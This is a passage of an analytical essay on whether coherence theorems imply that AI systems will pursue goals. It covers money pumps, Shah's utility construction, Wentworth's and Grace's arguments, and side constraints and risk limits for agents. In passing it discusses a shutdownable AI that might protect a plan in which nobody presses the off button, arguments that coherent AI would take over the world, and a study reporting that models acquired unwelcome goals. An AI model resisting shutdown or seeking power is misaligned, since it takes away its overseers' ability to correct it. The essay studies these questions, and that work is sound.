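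Both seem to be right, but about different periods of time. A complete ranking can describe what the agent does within one plan, but there may be no single ranking that describes what it does across many plans. Wentworth cares about behavior within one plan because of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that people can switch off. In that proposal, a system has gaps between outcomes that differ in when it is shut down, so that it has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Wentworth fears that the system will settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then protect that plan. Petersen answers that the proposal does not rely only on gaps and a look-back rule, but includes further conditions to prevent this.

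The rule also uses resources, because the agent needs memory to keep track of what it has turned down. Some of Thornley's critics think that an agent with complete preferences is simpler, and that people trying to build the most powerful system they can will probably end up with something close to one. If so, there would be reason to expect complete preferences even if no one could exploit gaps in an agent's preferences.

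### Which preference gives way

Reordering is still the only one of the four repairs that leaves the agent with circular preferences content with what it has. As with Yudkowsky's pizza toppings, the money pump doesn't determine which of the three preferences the agent should give up. Whichever it gives up, the new agent will pay for a swap that the old agent would have paid to reverse.

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first | Swap the new agent will pay for |
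|---|---|---|
| Cherry over apple | Apple, banana, cherry | Cherry for apple |
| Apple over banana | Banana, cherry, apple | Apple for banana |
| Banana over cherry | Cherry, apple, banana | Banana for cherry |

Bales uses the first of these to show that a repair can be bad by the standards of the agent that makes it. He imagines an AI with circular preferences among A, B and C, which trains a successor whose preferences aren't circular. The successor prefers A to C and will pay to get A. Its maker prefers C to A, so from the maker's point of view the successor is spending resources to make things worse. This assumes that the maker cares which outcome occurs, no matter who causes it. If it cared only about which of the three it had itself, it wouldn't mind what its successor bought. If the assumption holds, though, an agent could reasonably accept an occasional loss to a trader rather than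 hand its resources to a successor with different aims.

The agent could also keep all its cyclic preferences and stop caring about cents, so that the payments no longer counted as a loss. As one commenter on Thornley's post points out, the argument shows that the agent must give something up, but it seems to depend on assuming that the desire to keep one's money takes priority over the cyclic preferences.

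Grace has asked why reform should make an agent more coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. It will buy an apple for two dollars and sell it for one, and it thinks neither trade makes it worse off. It could lose any amount of money by repeating these trades, or gain any amount by reversing them. If it also values a loaf of bread at two dollars, then the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples to it. Its preferences imply that it is indifferent among almost everything, including whether it becomes more or less coherent. Grace notes that people seem to become more coherent over time, but she wanted an argument that would also apply to a very different kind of mind.

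The direction may have to come from outside the agent, from a designer or a training process that already favours certain results. Even then, either could stop the loss without changing the agent's preferences. For example, the owner of the system that wasted most of its server time changing jobs could try to work out which of the three jobs the system should prefer, or could add a rule that it must finish each job before starting another. With that rule, the system would finish all three in time, though its preferences would still be circular.

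## What efficient spending reveals about final aims

The best argument that efficient spending reveals what an agent wants comes from a hospital budget. Suppose Robert, the administrator in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, wants to save lives. He funds a programme that costs $1 million per life saved, but not another that would cost $100,000 per life. Moving $1 million from the first programme to the second would lose one life and save ten, so nine more people would live at no extra cost. No trader is exploiting Robert, but until he moves the money, he is giving up lives he wants to save and getting nothing in return.

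He can keep moving money until no move helps. Programmes usually do less good per dollar as they grow, because a sensible hospital starts with the patients who are cheapest to save. Write L_i′ for the number of lives that one more dollar would save in programme i at its present level of funding. Moving a dollar from programme j to programme i then changes the total number of lives saved by about

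L_i′ − L_j′.

If the difference is above zero, Robert should make the move. When no move helps, the last dollar saves the same number of lives in every programme he funds, and a dollar would save no more than that in any programme he leaves out. If the last dollar saves 1/500,000 of a life in each funded programme, Robert acts as though he would pay up to $500,000 to save a life. Anyone could work out that price from what he funded and what he turned down.

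Robert may never have thought of a price per life. Yudkowsky took him from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which most of the subjects were angry that he would weigh a child's life against other uses of the money. Robert could share their anger and just rearrange the budget until he sees no way to save more lives. His choices may also fit a range of prices. If he takes every option costing less than $500,000 per life and refuses every option costing more than $600,000, with no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

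The rule works only for options that are small compared with the budget. A $200 million scheme that would save 100,000 lives is a bargain at $2,000 each, but Robert can't afford it. With his last $4 million, he may have to pass up a $5 million programme that would save fifteen people and choose a $4 million one that would save eight.

### Exchange rates between aims

An efficient agent with several aims also reveals how it trades them against each other. Suppose Robert gives more weight to a child than to an old person. On one ward he gives up saving eight old people to save two children, which makes sense if he counts a child as worth at least four old people. On another ward he gives up saving one child to save two old people, which makes sense if he counts a child as worth at most two. No single rate fits both choices. If he makes the first trade once and the second twice, he saves as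 many children as if he had made neither trade, but four more old people die.

Yudkowsky's general claim is that either some rate fits all of Robert's choices, or Robert could save more people in one group without losing any in another. If he spends efficiently, and w is the number of old people he counts as equal to one child, then

w × (children saved by the last dollar spent on children) = old people saved by the last dollar spent on the old.

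If an efficient hospital administrator's last $100,000 would save either one child or five old people, then w, the weight he gives a child's life relative to an old person's, is 5. Another administrator with a w of 1 and a third with a w of 50 could be equally efficient while funding very different wards.

We can therefore learn quite a lot about Robert from the accounts, but only because Yudkowsky has already told us that Robert is trying to save lives.

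### What the hospital example takes for granted

Yudkowsky says his reasoning requires that Robert not care about money at all. If Robert took pride in a large reserve, leaving $10 million in the bank would not be waste. Paying extra for a local firm's dialysis machine would not be waste either if he wanted the firm to have the money.

The example also depends on a list of what money buys. An auditor who counted square metres of clean floor instead of lives would think Robert very wasteful. The auditor could try other lists until one made Robert look efficient, but more than one list might do that.

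Even if lives are the right thing to count, they may not be Robert's final aim. An administrator who wanted a bonus for every life saved, or wanted the hospital to top a league table of lives saved, would fund the same programmes. To tell these administrators apart, we would have to offer them a choice where their aims lead to different actions, such as whether to secretly save a stranger at another hospital.

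Economists have an exact version of this limit. Suppose an agent goes shopping for fruit on two days.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | What the agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 bananas | $5 | $4 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 banana | $5 | $4 |

On each day, the agent could have bought the other day's basket for a dollar less. Buying the baskets in the opposite order would have left it with the same fruit and two more dollars. No utility function on which more fruit is better fits these choices. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a set of purchases fits some such function exactly when it contains no conflict of this kind, including conflicts that run through a chain of several purchases. One common score for consistency is the fraction to which the agent's budgets would have to shrink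 for the conflict to disappear. This agent scores 0.8, compared with 1 for a consistent shopper.

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes using tests like this on AI systems, because nobody has to decide beforehand which answers are right. He reports an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to divide budgets in four areas, including food and financial risk. Its average scores were above 0.997, higher than those of people in similar experiments. The test was not very demanding, since it used few budgets and each covered only two goods. But even a perfect score on a harder test would not have shown what the model was pursuing, if anything, because many different utility functions fit any finite list of purchases.

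Andrews also advises testers to give a model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that a model should answer consistently across roles. A model that shops consistently, first as a frugal student and then as a gourmet, has revealed the tastes of two characters, and its own aims, if it has any, could differ from both.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility, though some seem to have acquired unwelcome goals. Ajayi and colleagues found in 2026 that a good deal of incoherence remains. If Mazeika and colleagues are right about the goals, they learned of them from what the models chose, since models with better goals would have been equally consistent.

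### Wentworth, Shah and the bacterium

Wentworth and Shah argued about these assumptions in the comments on Yudkowsky's article. Wentworth thought critics had missed that coherence theorems let us derive a utility function from a notion of resources and outcomes. In his account, we assume that a system generally wants more of some resource, if only to exchange it for something else. If the system spends the resource to get from Y to X, we infer that it prefers X. If it reaches a state that it could certainly have reached by spending less of the resource, it isn't maximising any utility function of the kind we were looking for.

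Wentworth's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which has limited energy and swims in search of food. If a biologist treated energy as the resource and growth as the outcome, a bacterium that regularly swam past a rich patch of sugar to reach a poor one would count as wasteful. Wentworth expects the theorems to have real consequences for *E. coli*, and he notes that experiments might prove those consequences false, which would also be informative.

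Shah agreed that the theorems have content if we specify the resource, assume that the system doesn't care how it uses the resource, and assume that it does care about other things the resource can affect. He added that these assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system. He objected to the abstract argument, which starts only from the fact that a system is intelligent. Wentworth replied that they basically agreed, though he thought Shah's article had left many readers thinking that useful applications are much rarer than they are.

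Their agreement leaves little support for the fourth step of the argument about AI, from coherence to the pursuit of outcomes. The biologist knows to count growth because natural selection has favoured bacteria that grow and divide. Someone forecasting the behaviour of a future AI system also needs a list of outcomes, and can't get it from the system's efficiency. Wentworth admits that the theorems assume resources exist. He would like a theorem that starts with an agent's decisions and works out what its resources are, but he thinks nobody has found one yet.

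### A utility function for any behaviour

If we leave out the list of outcomes, maximising expected utility excludes no behaviour at all. Shah proves this with a short construction, which he found in earlier work. A history h is everything an agent has observed and done so far, and a policy is a rule that picks an action after each history. For any policy whatever, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

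The policy maximises U because an agent that follows it scores 1 at every step, and no agent can do better in the same number of steps.

Suppose Shah's twitching robot jerks its left arm, then its right leg, then its left arm again. Its utility function awards a point for each of these movements in that order, so the robot scores three. If it had plugged itself in instead of making the second twitch, it would have scored two.

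A researcher who had published a similar construction pointed out a flaw in the simple version, which the charger example illustrates. If the robot's battery were about to run out, missing one twitch to recharge might let it score thousands of points later. The fix is to award no points after the robot first departs from its policy. It then gains nothing by recharging unless its policy already included doing so. By contrast, a robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have a use for a charger and perhaps for much more.

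The construction shows that an agent can maximise expected utility without aiming at any result beyond its next movement. So the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't imply that it seeks outcomes. Shah thinks this inference should have looked strange from the start, because it goes from the claim that nobody can take a system's resources with certainty to the claim that the system will take over the world.

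The construction doesn't show that the robot wants to twitch, or that anyone is likely to build a highly capable system like this, and Shah thinks nobody would. The function also doesn't help us predict what the robot will do, because we have to know each twitch before we can write the function down. One reader calls it the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

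Another of Shah's critics suggests that we should credit a system with aims when that is the easiest way to predict it. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves more easily by asking which move would win than by working through its code. For the twitching robot, "it will twitch again" is shorter than any account of its aims, and just as accurate. On this view the chess program seeks an outcome and the robot doesn't, even though both maximise some utility function. Shah answers that the test depends partly on how much the observer knows. Many people can best predict their laptop by supposing that it wants something, but that gives them no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

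Bales uses the same freedom to explain away a money pump. In his example, a trader pays a penny for each of three swaps, from an apple to a banana, then to a carrot, then back to an apple. The trader's preferences look circular, but its tastes may depend on the time.

| | Fruit it wants at that time | Fruit it has if it trades | Fruit it has if it never trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | banana | banana | apple |
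| Time 2 | carrot | carrot | apple |
| Time 3 | apple | apple | apple |

Suppose the trader values having the right fruit at the right time at 1, any other fruit at 0, and a penny at 0.1. Trading is then worth 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 to it, while keeping the apple throughout is worth 1. The trader makes the same three swaps and pays the same three pennies as the victim of a money pump, but by its own preferences it has spent them well.

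We therefore learn nothing from the claim that an AI system maximises expected utility unless we limit the utility functions it might have. Bales adds that we must also limit the beliefs it might have. If an administrator believes that giving one child a liver will save a thousand people, he can pay $1 million for it and still be maximising the number of lives he expects to save.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which Wentworth posted in 2024, shows how much follows from assuming that only the final state has value. An agent moves between states of the world for a fixed number of steps, with no chance involved. Suppose it can get from any state to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. If this policy is the best one, state A must be at least as good as state B, because an agent that starts in A never moves to B. By the same reasoning, B must be at least as good as A. This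 holds for every pair of states, so the policy is the best one only if all final states are equally good, in which case every other policy is just as good.

The proof involves no trader and no money, so Wentworth uses it to answer people who say that nobody will bother to pump an AI system. But it assumes that nothing before the end has value. If earlier steps can have value too, every policy fits some utility function again, because we can attach a large enough reward to whatever the agent does next. Wentworth concludes that coherence constrains agents that mainly care about distant results, but only weakly constrains agents that mainly care about what they are doing now.

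An agent that fails his test hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A caretaker robot with orders to leave every room as it finds it would fail, even though its owner would be satisfied. Passing doesn't prove that an agent has an outcome as its final aim either. A robot that always carries boxes to the cellar passes because its behavior is consistent with wanting them there, but it might equally well like carrying boxes downstairs.

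Bales sees a drawback in any such limit. The original argument was attractive because it seemed to offer predictions about AI from almost no assumptions, but with a limit, the forecaster must first know something about the systems' aims. Studying today's systems might help if future ones are developed from present techniques. Capable agents might also tend to have simple utility functions, perhaps because simple ones take less computation. But Bales wonders whether we would then learn more from this knowledge than from expected utility theory.

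### Preferences inside the agent

Grace accepts that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but she thinks this is of little help to forecasters, who want to know which behaviour is likely. The pressure to avoid losses can make some behaviour more likely without making any impossible. She also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can think up preferences that would justify its actions, because coherence depends on the preferences the agent actually has.

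Her example is a software assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user. It offers to pay $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a better membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership without mornings. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes talking to the gym's sales program or agreeing to things. If instead it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but the weight it gives each varies from one comparison to the next, then it has lost a dollar a week by its own preferences. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to, and it will then behave differently.

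Grace compares such agents to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting in their car. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so they aren't going anywhere. The cars look alike from the street, but the second couple will probably agree on a destination and drive off.

Her argument distinguishes two traders that look the same in Bales's example. One wants a banana at time 1 and a carrot at time 2, and it has no reason to change. The other has ordinary circular preferences and gets nothing it wants for its three pennies. If both come to understand exactly what their trades add up to, the first will keep paying, and the second has a reason to stop. Grace concedes the point about the first trader in an example of her own. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is not incoherent,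 so it faces no internal pressure to change. Someone could gain five blue balls a week by selling it a red ball every Tuesday and buying the ball back every Wednesday, but the agent would in effect be renting the ball for the day it valued it most.

The agent's owner, like the company that pays for wasted compute, might still want to change the agent. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI system buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together have done worse than you could have.

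In the comments on Grace's article, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that nobody can yet say what a preference inside a system is. Grace had suggested that part of an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that this again defines preferences by behaviour, and Shah has shown that behaviour alone fits too many utility functions.

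Ngo compares expected utility to health points in a computer game. A character loses points when it is hurt and dies at zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more of them is always better. Real people can also be hurt and die, so the points have something to do with health, but we wouldn't learn much about the human body from the theorems.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, used the comparison to argue the opposite. Suppose someone proved that doctors choosing which patients to treat first should act as though each patient had a number of health points, and that similar injuries took away similar numbers of points. He said this would be a great advance in medicine, even if nobody had defined injury. Ngo agreed that such a system could help doctors set priorities, but thought it would be a poor guide for someone building an artificial liver,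 who needs to understand cells, tissues and metabolism. An engineer who aimed for the liver with the most health points would be using an idea with no clear meaning at that level.

Ngo's objection limits Grace's argument more than it refutes it. Some systems search for actions that raise a score explicitly written into their code, and for these we know at least one place to look for a preference. The gym assistant is a harder case, because whether it is losing a dollar a week or getting exactly what it prefers depends on how it works. If "preference" has no clear meaning there, neither does the claim that the assistant is under pressure to change, though we can still say that its user is paying too much.

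### Whether coherence can create an aim

Grace and Shah disagree less than their titles suggest. In the same discussion, Grace said that a system weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She thinks the pressure towards coherence turns weak goals into strong ones. She asked Shah whether he objected only to the assumption that an intelligent system will weakly have goals, and he said that this was basically right.

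Shah never doubted that an agent that cares about fairly simple things will pursue them better as it becomes more coherent. But he says that anyone who starts with such an agent has already assumed that it has goals. He can imagine a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions from a store of knowledge) that doesn't care about anything. He also questioned whether GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cared about anything.

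Neither of them knows how strong the pressure is. Grace suspects that it vanishes for systems with no goals, but she can't say whether it becomes strong as soon as a system has some slight drive, or only when the system is already close to perfect consistency. She notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. In her later summary for AI Impacts, which Shah approved, she mentions a pressure towards pursuing goals only for systems that already pursue them to some small degree.

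To see whether coherence could make an agent start pursuing outcomes, we can take agents with different initial preferences, remove whatever causes them losses, and check what they want afterwards.

| What the agent starts with | What it loses by its own preferences | What it wants once the loss stops |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences, like a robot whose motors follow random numbers | Nothing | Nothing |
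| Circular preferences among three fruits | Cents it could have spent on fruit | The same fruits, in a consistent order |
| Circular preferences among three ways of greeting visitors, and a dislike of delay | Time spent switching between greetings | The same greetings, in a consistent order, and no delay |
| A wish to deliver parcels, and a habit of circling each block that serves no preference | Time it could have spent delivering parcels | To deliver parcels |

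Stopping the loss does not give the agent a new final aim in any of these cases. The fruit-swapper still cares about fruit. The agent with the greetings still cares about its own conduct, and is no more interested than before in what its visitors do after they leave. Either agent might adopt new aims as means to what it already wants, as Omohundro's chess robot comes to want money for chess books.

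Coherence doesn't rule out new final aims. An agent that resolved a conflict between its preferences by deciding that it wanted to ride a dolphin, as in Grace's joke, might be coherent afterwards. But coherence gives it no reason to prefer that solution to one that keeps more of what it wanted before. Something other than coherence would have to favour the change for an agent that cares only about its own conduct to start caring about distant results. Shah himself thinks people are likely to build systems with goals, because of what they want from those systems. In 2026, one of his critics argued that training which grades results will remove odd preferences about histories.

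The agent that circles the block already wants to deliver parcels, which gives it a reason to drop the habit, since circling wastes time and serves nothing it prefers. One of Shah's readers suggested that if any part of a system pursues goals, that part will tend to get rid of behaviour that doesn't. If most of what a system did was habit like this, even a weak wish for some result could come to direct nearly everything it did. An observer would see a mostly aimless system become single-minded, even though the wish itself had not changed.

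This happens only to behaviour that the agent doesn't value. Suppose the agent likes circling blocks for its own sake, and each circuit takes two minutes. It can then compare two minutes of circling with two minutes of delivering, as Robert compares children with old people. If it values the circling more, it can keep circling every block without wasting any time.

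## Side constraints and narrow tasks in agents that waste nothing

An agent that likes circling blocks would skip a circuit for enough extra deliveries. A side constraint is stricter, because the agent won't break the rule however good the result. To test whether an agent can have such a rule and still waste nothing, we can design one and try to money-pump it.

One example is a program that trades on a stock exchange. Each morning it lists the trades it could make, removes the illegal ones, and makes the most profitable trade that remains. If no legal trade would make a profit, it does nothing. The table compares it with a program that maximizes profit whether or not the trade is legal, and with a cruder law-abiding program that makes the profit-maximizer's chosen trade if it is legal and otherwise makes no trade.

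| | Best illegal trade | Best legal trade | Profit-seeker earns | Law-abiding trader earns | Copying trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $900 | $500 | $900 | $500 | $0 |
| Tuesday | $200 | $400 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Wednesday | $300 | loses $50 | $300 | $0 | $0 |
| Thursday | $700 | $600 | $700 | $600 | $0 |
| Total | | | $2,300 | $1,500 | $400 |

If nobody fines the profit-seeker, the law-abiding trader earns $800 less over the four days. The copying trader earns $1,900 less, because it makes no trades on Monday and Thursday even though good legal trades are available.

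Both law-abiding programs maximise a utility function over actions. Let B(s) be the most profitable legal trade in situation s, where making no trade counts as a legal trade with no profit. The law-abiding trader's function is

U(s, a) = 1 if a = B(s), and 0 otherwise.

The copying trader's function assigns 1 to the profit-seeker's choice when that choice is legal, 1 to making no trade when it isn't, and 0 to anything else. Shah's construction provides a function like this for any behaviour, so we can't infer much from its existence. But the copying trader is useful, unlike Shah's twitching robot, and an owner who fears lawsuits might prefer it to the program that earns $2,300.

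Now an exploiter offers to swap the trader's bond X for Y, then Y for Z, then Z for X, with a fee each time. All the swaps are legal. Let V be the profit the trader expects from holding a bond. It accepts a swap only if the new bond is worth more than the old one by more than the fee, so it would accept all three only if

V(Y) − V(X) > f₁, V(Z) − V(Y) > f₂ and V(X) − V(Z) > f₃.

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so the fees would have to add up to less than zero, and the exploiter would be paying the trader. The legal rule doesn't weaken this result, because it can stop the trader from accepting a swap but never makes it accept a losing one. The trader does have to look ahead, since a bond it can't legally resell is worth less to it.

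The trader could have had the missing $800 only by breaking the law, and it prefers $1,500 without crimes to $2,300 with three, so forgoing the money isn't waste. It would waste money if it made $350 on Tuesday when another legal trade paid $400. We can put a price on the rule by working out the most the trader should pay for a licence that makes the day's best illegal trade legal: $400 on Monday, $300 on Wednesday and $100 on Thursday. Without the licence, it won't make the trade for any sum.

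### Keeping a rule and promoting it

The term "side constraint" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who describes rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as "moral side constraints upon what we may do". The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) places this phrase at the centre of his theory. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the idea with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that will kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent person. If the sheriff's goal were to minimise innocent deaths, he would have a strong reason to execute that person. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* explains that Nozick sees no dilemma here because the sheriff must not kill but has no matching duty to stop others from killing.

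In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Christian Tarsney applies the same idea to a single person's conduct over time. Someone with a side constraint against lying won't tell a lie now, even if it's the only way to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later.

Suppose the trader has a rule against filing false reports. Its response to two offers shows what kind of rule this is.

| What the agent does | One false report now prevents ten by rivals | One false report now prevents five of its own |
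|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | Refuses | Refuses |
| Minimises its own breaches | Refuses | Files it |
| Minimises everyone's breaches | Files it | Files it |

An agent that will break a rule once to reduce the total number of breaches is acting for the sake of the outcome, so the rule has become a goal about outcomes. Unlike an agent that simply follows the rule, one that minimises everyone's breaches would also have a reason to spy on its rivals and control what they do.

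A programmer could make this change by accident. Suppose the trader's utility is its profit minus $1 million for each false report. If one false report today would prevent five later ones, the trader files it, because the penalty is $1 million instead of $5 million. Raising the penalty per report strengthens the trader's incentive to file today's.

Shah's method, which stops awarding points after the first departure from a policy, works better here. If the trader scores a point for each lawful choice until it first breaks the law, it gains nothing by lying today to prevent lies next month, because it would lose a month of points. But after one breach it would have no more points to gain and so no reason to obey the law. The original design avoids both problems by ruling out illegal acts at every choice, without counting past or future breaches.

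An agent that refuses to lie once and then has to lie five times has not done worse by its own preferences, because it never had a preference about the total number of lies. Someone who wants as few lies as possible would say that it did worse than it could have.

### How much risk a rule allows

So far the trader has known which trades are illegal, but in practice it might think there is a 3 per cent chance that it has misread the law and a trade is illegal. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer considers three ways an absolute rule could deal with this kind of risk. The rule could forbid every act that has any chance of breaking it, but then the agent could do almost nothing, since nearly any act might break a promise it has forgotten. The rule could forbid only acts that are certain to break it, but then it would almost never apply, because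 almost nothing is certain. Or the rule could set a limit on the probability of a breach, above which no benefit can justify the act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that any particular limit seems arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive a limit. He imagines having tickets to a big game and half remembering a promise to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. He assumes that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and that breaking one is worse than any boredom. Let p be the probability that he made the promise.

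| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise | p | 0 |
| Enjoying the game, having promised nothing | p | 1 − p |
| Painting, having promised nothing | 1 | 1 − p |

When p is at least one half, painting does at least as well as the game on every line and better on some, so he should paint. Tarsney admits that a limit of 50 per cent is much too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and he allows that other grounds could justify stricter limits. The arbitrariness of the limit matters less to an engineer, who can choose one as builders choose a safety margin.

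A harder problem appears when risks combine. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and two profitable acts each have an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a forbidden harm. The limit allows either act. But the chance that at least one of them causes harm is

1 − 0.97² = 0.0591,

or 5.91 per cent, so the limit forbids the two together. Huemer's objection is that two acts should be acceptable together if each is acceptable whether or not the agent does the other. This condition excludes cases like a bomb that becomes safe if an expert cuts the red wire or the blue one, but explodes if she cuts both.

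The best-known example comes from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006). Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. His rule allows him to kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and he can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing. If each has a 3 per cent chance of being innocent, and he may shoot when the risk of killing an innocent person is at most 5 per cent, he may shoot either one. He may therefore kill both with two bullets but, implausibly, not with one, because the combined risk of that single shot would exceed the limit.

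### Budgets, persons and single choices

The marksman could treat the limit as a budget for everything he does. After taking a 3 per cent risk, he could take another of at most about 2.06 per cent, since 1 − 0.95/0.97 = 0.0206. This budget forbids both ways of shooting the two skiers. For an agent that wastes nothing, risk would then be a resource like money. A trader that used up its risk budget on a $10 deal would have to pass up a $1,000 deal that came along later.

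Huemer finds this unworkable for large numbers of acts. Suppose a court had a 5 per cent limit on the chance of ever punishing an innocent person. Even if each defendant it convicted had only a one in 20,000 chance of being innocent, it would reach the limit after about a thousand convictions. If each juror had a separate limit, one jury might need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt while another needed to be 99 per cent sure, because the second jury's members had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence. Software raises the same difficulty. If an owner runs a thousand copies of a trader that keeps within its limit, someone has to decide whether the copies share one limit.

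Another repair sets the limit separately for each person at risk. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends this for rules based on what an individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 3 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, so on this view the marksman may shoot both.

The problem returns when two acts threaten the same person. The repair also gives a terrible answer in one of Huemer's examples. The limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The limit forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because no inhabitant faces more than a 10 per cent chance of death.

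Tarsney would judge each choice on its own, and he counts shooting two skiers with one bullet as two choices if the marksman could have shot them separately. If the only available shot would hit both, that is one choice, and the limit forbids it. He concedes this is very counterintuitive, but thinks every absolute rule that allows some risk has to set a strange boundary somewhere.

His argument starts with an agent who takes a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If that is acceptable, it seems acceptable to do it a thousand times, with different people each time. The agent then has about a 99.996 per cent chance of killing someone, and will kill ten people on average. It shouldn't matter if all thousand acts happen at once, or at the press of one button. But a button that is certain to kill ten people and save 10,000 hardly seems worse, and an absolute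 rule against killing forbids pressing it.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2024) suggests judging an act's risk by how abnormal it would be for the act to cause harm, rather than how probable. If each of two acts would cause harm only in abnormal circumstances, the same is true of the pair, so a rule based on abnormality can avoid this trap. An AI system would still need a measure of abnormality, which is harder to get from data than a probability.

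### Whether a risk limit opens the agent to a pump

A trader that allows itself each of two acts but forbids doing both has inconsistent standards. If it does both, it takes more risk than it would accept in one act, and if it stops after one, it gives up a profit. Neither is a money pump, because the trader hasn't yet paid anyone for nothing.

A limit on single acts can produce something closer to a money pump. Suppose the marksman has one bullet that would hit both skiers and can buy another for a dollar. He buys it and shoots the skiers separately. The result and the overall risk are the same as with one bullet, but he is a dollar poorer. Judged only by results, he has wasted the dollar. If he cares how much risk he takes in each act, he has paid for a way of saving both groups that his rule allows.

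Mitchell Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, makes this kind of reply for AI systems with absolute constraints, which he wants designers to use as a safeguard. He thinks a system that concludes it should kill millions of people is far more likely to have the wrong aims than to be right about what we would want. To handle risk, he gives each breach of duty a negative weight, multiplies that weight by the probability of the breach, and rounds the result. Ordinary benefits decide between acts whose rounded weights are equal.

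If one killing has a weight of −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest tenth, a 3 per cent risk of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.03, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. The shot that endangers both skiers, counted as one act, has an expected weight of −0.06, which rounds to −0.1. A one-in-a-billion risk of killing a billion people has an expected weight of −1, so the agent doesn't ignore it despite its low probability. Barrington notices that someone could split one certain killing into many acts, each with a small chance of killing. He suggests finer rounding for agents that have already taken risks, which brings back something like a budget.

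Agents of this kind violate the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. If an agent should do the same thing whichever way some uncertain fact turns out, the principle requires it to do that thing before it finds out. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with a bullet in one chamber. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people; otherwise it will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, though he thinks it good to save them.

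If Ronnie knew the bullet was in the first chamber, his duty would forbid him to fire. If he knew it was in another, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But while he doesn't know, the risk of killing her is only 1 per cent, which rounds to zero, and the possible benefit is enormous, so he should fire.

Barrington argues that this doesn't make Ronnie irrational. Money-pump arguments judge an agent by the value of the outcomes it gets, but an agent with absolute duties also judges its acts by whether they keep those duties. When it gives up a better outcome to keep a duty, it isn't worse off by its own standards.

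That reply doesn't cover every trade an exploiter could offer. Suppose the exploiter holds the gun and charges Ronnie a cent to set it to fire. Ronnie pays, but before the gun goes off, the exploiter opens the cylinder and shows him where the bullet is. Wherever it is, Ronnie now pays another cent to cancel. The gun never fires, and Ronnie has lost two cents. By his own standards he has gained nothing, because he could have kept his duty equally well by refusing the first trade.

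Ronnie can avoid the loss by looking ahead. If he knows that the exploiter will open the cylinder, he knows he will cancel, so he won't pay the first cent. The exploiter could then charge him a cent to leave the cylinder closed. Paying for ignorance would be odd, but it would buy Ronnie a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving many people. The rule leaves Ronnie with inconsistent standards, so an exploiter can impose a sure loss on him if he doesn't foresee the next offer.

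An agent can also have a risk limit and still satisfy all four axioms of expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that caps the total value of ordinary benefits and makes a breach bad enough to outweigh that maximum. Suppose profit, however large, is never worth more than 100 to the trader, and a breach is worth −2,000. The trader will then never choose a guaranteed breach for profit, and it will never accept more than a 5 per cent risk of one (100/2,000).

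This trader also handles the two 3 per cent acts consistently. Each has an expected loss of 0.03 × 2,000 = 60. Starting from zero, the trader will do one only if the profit is worth more than 60. That leaves less than 40 to gain from the other, too little to justify another expected loss of 60. Huemer's principle doesn't apply, because neither act is worth doing after the other, though each may be worth doing alone.

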